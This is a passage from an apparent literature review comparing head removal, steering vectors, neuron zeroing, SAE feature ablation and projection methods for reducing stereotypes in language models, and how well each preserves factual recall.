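A random control suggests that part of the reduction is not specific to the selected heads. Without the prompt, zeroing 12 heads identified partly by using the invented country lowered the average stereotype score from 1.18 to 0.87. Zeroing 12 random heads lowered it to 1.03, almost half as large a drop. The selected heads matter, but a damaged model may also write less stereotyped text because it writes less specific text.

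Steering did better on stereotypes that were not used to build the edits. On 66 prompts covering 45 such stereotypes, the average score was 0.42 in the unedited models, 0.16 with the prompt, 0.08 with heads removed and 0.03 with steering. Surprisingly, a vector built from paragraphs about, say, lateness suppressed many unrelated stereotypes. The vector may encode something general, such as a neutral tone or a tendency to avoid describing groups of people.

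That would be useful for reducing stereotypes, but it could also suppress facts. A model should still describe a country's cuisine correctly after losing the stereotype that its people all love spicy food. *BiasGym* interprets its results as evidence that stereotypes and factual knowledge have separate mechanisms. MMLU is too broad to show this separation, and a better test would measure recall of facts about the same countries.

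Its results on gender have the same limitation. In Llama 3 8B, the share of StereoSet sentences on which the model preferred the gender stereotype fell from 75.3% to 50.3% with steering and 53.2% with head removal. Both are close to the ideal of 50%, but StereoSet does not test recall of factual gender.

### SAE features and simpler directions

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on a much larger scale, using Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It tests whether they can make a model bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests, rather than whether they can remove a bias. It uses 500 concepts at each of two layers in each model.

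Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. A second test measured how well each method detected the concept in a text.

Wu and colleagues tuned the steering methods more evenly than is usual. For each method and concept, they tried 14 strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the requests, and reported its score on the other half. The table gives averages over the four layers.

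| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting worked best for steering, and a simple difference in means beat the SAE features. The difference in means needed 144 labelled texts for each concept, whereas the SAEs had learned from unlabelled text. But the concepts came from descriptions of the SAEs' own features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to match it.

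Those descriptions, which a language model had written, were often poor. Wu and colleagues note that they tend to focus on individual words and miss broader ideas. Shi and colleagues add that a network need not use a feature even if the feature has an accurate description.

Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Similarly, the linear probe was among the best methods for detection and the worst for steering. This fits the later finding by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov that choosing better features improved SAE steering on this benchmark by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9, depending on the layer. Better selection could roughly close the gap with difference in means, which originally scored 1.1 to 1.7 times as high as SAE steering, while prompting scored four to eight times as high.

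However, the steering scores are weak evidence about SAE ablation, because Wu and colleagues added a fixed multiple of a feature's direction, whereas ablation subtracts an amount that varies with the input. The detection scores are more relevant because they measure how accurately a feature responds to its concept. The detection test included texts that used a related word in a different sense. With a well-chosen feature, the SAEs were only slightly worse at detection than the difference in means.

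The earlier paper *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) compared the two kinds of direction on a well-understood task, the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. The researchers built a "supervised" dictionary from labels for properties such as which name appears where. Its features controlled the model's answers better than SAE features did, although the SAE features were interpretable.

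They also found that an SAE can miss a property the model uses if a slightly stronger one masks it. An SAE could miss a weak gender stereotype in the same way if factual gender masks it. But the ranking may depend on how one chooses and edits the features, since Makelov reported in a follow-up the same year that SAE features could match supervised ones for steering on this task.

### Neurons and SAE features on gender

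The neuron experiments of Veloso and Schütze and the SAE experiments of Shan and Mueller seem to contradict each other. Zeroing neurons damaged factual gender along with the stereotype, while ablating SAE features reduced bias and preserved the model's ability to label names. This may be because SAE features separate information that neurons mix together. But neither study tested both methods, and other differences between the studies could explain most of the disagreement.

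There is little disagreement about gender. Shan and Mueller's best edit from the gender tasks lowered occupation bias by only 6–7%, so preserving name recognition was not difficult. Their result for race was stronger, with bias falling by about a third, but Veloso and Schütze did not study race.

Shan and Mueller also tested an easier kind of recall, the gender of names such as "Mary". Veloso and Schütze also used words such as "sister", which can replace "nurse" in the same sentence. Their results suggest that names share fewer components with other gendered words. The circuits they found on name prompts were the worst at reproducing the model's behaviour on other kinds of prompt, while those for words like "sister" were the best. An edit could therefore preserve the model's recall of gender for names but damage it for words like "sister".

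The studies measured recall differently too. Shan and Mueller counted right answers, while Veloso and Schütze also measured probabilities. If an edit lowers the probability of "Female" for Mary from 95% to 60%, the answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Counting answers can also hide a partial reduction in bias.

The size of the edit also matters. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed 10 neurons in Llama, the expected answer lost 4.1 points on stereotyped prompts and 1.4 on factual ones, a ratio of about three to one. With 50 neurons, the ratio was less than two to one. The smaller edit was more selective but left most of the stereotype in place.

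The edits acted at different points in the computation. Shan and Mueller edited at the name and occupation tokens, before the model began to write the label. Many of the shared neurons that Veloso and Schütze could interpret were in late layers, where some sharing is unavoidable. Some of the apparent advantage of SAE features may therefore come from editing earlier, and neurons at the same tokens and layers might separate bias from recall equally well.

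The SAE edit also had side effects, and it removed about 2,100 features, compared with 50 neurons. The gender edit that Shan and Mueller selected on occupations raised the perplexity of the model's output by 70.5% while reducing bias by only 3.5%. In their race-and-occupation category, only 73.6% of the labels were valid on average, and they excluded invalid answers from the analysis.

The study's most selective edit for race used features that contributed to the answer but were not among the most correlated with race. With features chosen using occupations, the edit lowered race bias by 28% and name accuracy by only 0.4 points, but it raised the education bias score by 73%, from 1.692 to 2.927. Whether the edit counts as selective therefore depends on which abilities one tests.

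Finally, the studies used different models, and even Veloso and Schütze's two models differed in whether the stereotype or the fact weakened more. The direct test would be to run their prompts on Shan and Mueller's model, Gemma 2 9B, removing neurons in one condition and SAE features in another until the stereotype falls by the same amount in both, and then compare the loss of factual gender.

### The missing three-way comparison

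None of the studies cited here compares head removal, steering and SAE ablation on the same bias with the same matched recall test. *SteerRM* leaves out head removal, and its steering was poorly tuned. *BiasGym* leaves out SAEs and tests only general knowledge. *AXBENCH* leaves out head removal and adds concepts instead of removing biases.

The table below lists the closest recall test for each method. The models and biases differ from row to row, so the table does not rank the methods.

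| Method | What it removes | Closest recall tested | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing attention heads | Everything the chosen heads write | Repeating a list in order, after removal of induction heads (Bajaj and colleagues) | Recall collapses once too many heads are gone, and the limit varies by model |
| Zeroing neurons | The chosen neurons' whole output | "She" after "sister" (Veloso and Schütze) | Factual gender falls with the stereotype |
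| Subtracting a fixed vector | The same amount from every input | Judging answers with equal formatting (Sun and colleagues) | It changes unbiased inputs too, and can reverse the bias |
| Projecting out one direction | Everything along that direction | Factual gender of professions (Holstege and colleagues) | It removes recall that overlaps with the bias |
| Oblique projection (SPLICE) | The bias directions, while protecting a labelled property | Factual gender of professions (Holstege and colleagues) | It can strengthen or weaken factual gender, and may distort middle layers |
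| Projection inside heads (ROBIN) | Four directions in each of 20 heads | None, only general text prediction (Jahan) | Its directions come from "he" and "she", so it may remove factual gender |
| SAE ablation, early layers with full replacement | Ten features and the reconstruction error | Judging answers with equal formatting (Sun and colleagues) | Most of the gap between easy and hard questions remains |
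| SAE ablation at names and occupations | 100 features in every second layer | Race and gender of names (Shan and Mueller) | It hardly reduces gender bias, and can increase other biases |
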